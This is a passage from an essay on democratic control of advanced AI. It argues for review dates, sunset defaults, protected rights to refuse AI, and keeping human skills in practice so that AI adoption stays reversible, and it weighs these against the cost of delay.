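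One objection is that a ruler cleverer than everyone else is bound to fail democratic tests. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so they are not rigged to fail everything. The argument also depends on people being unable to follow the system's reasoning, however well it is explained. If better tools could translate that reasoning, the problem would be an engineering one. A country would be unwise to make such an arrangement permanent before it knew whether this was possible.

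### Review dates, reversibility and rights to refuse

A success criterion needs a date on which people must reconsider it, while they can still act on their conclusions. As an illustration, if the chance that people could reverse course started at 100% and fell by a tenth each year as they grew more dependent on AI, it would be 81% after two years and about 35% after ten. Reviews should therefore be most frequent at the beginning.

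A review also needs a default for when no decision is reached. If an arrangement continues unless people stop it, those who benefit can keep it just by delaying, whereas they have to make their case again if it lapses unless renewed. The Roman republic limited its emergency dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. But Rost stresses that the limit held because other powerful Romans could enforce it, and modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies.

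Without review dates, an early consultation could do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as important and climate change as a long-term problem. Later governments could have cited it as a reason to do nothing. Landemore's first draft carries the same risk if her slower tiers never happen, so it should have an expiry date.

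Protected rights to refuse AI, such as a right to a human doctor or to appeal to a human judge, would help those who lost the vote. These rights would also keep alternatives in use, so that people could compare them at the next review.

All this has a downside, which is greatest if it delays useful AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A one in 14,000 risk of human extinction amounts to about as many expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. A year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than that would save more lives than it lost, but only if people used the time well and less careful developers did not catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

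Most review clauses, however, don't require anyone to wait. A hospital can start using an AI system today under a licence that lapses in two years, and only irreversible steps need to wait. Slow procedures can also delay protection. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though its power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. This would let officials act within hours while remaining accountable to the public.

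Reversibility has to be practical as well as legal. A hospital can't stop using its AI system if nobody there remembers how to treat patients without it. Some doctors, engineers, farmers and civil servants would have to keep practising skills that machines had made unnecessary in daily work. A country that chose abundance but wanted to be able to change its mind would therefore still need many of its people to maintain these skills.
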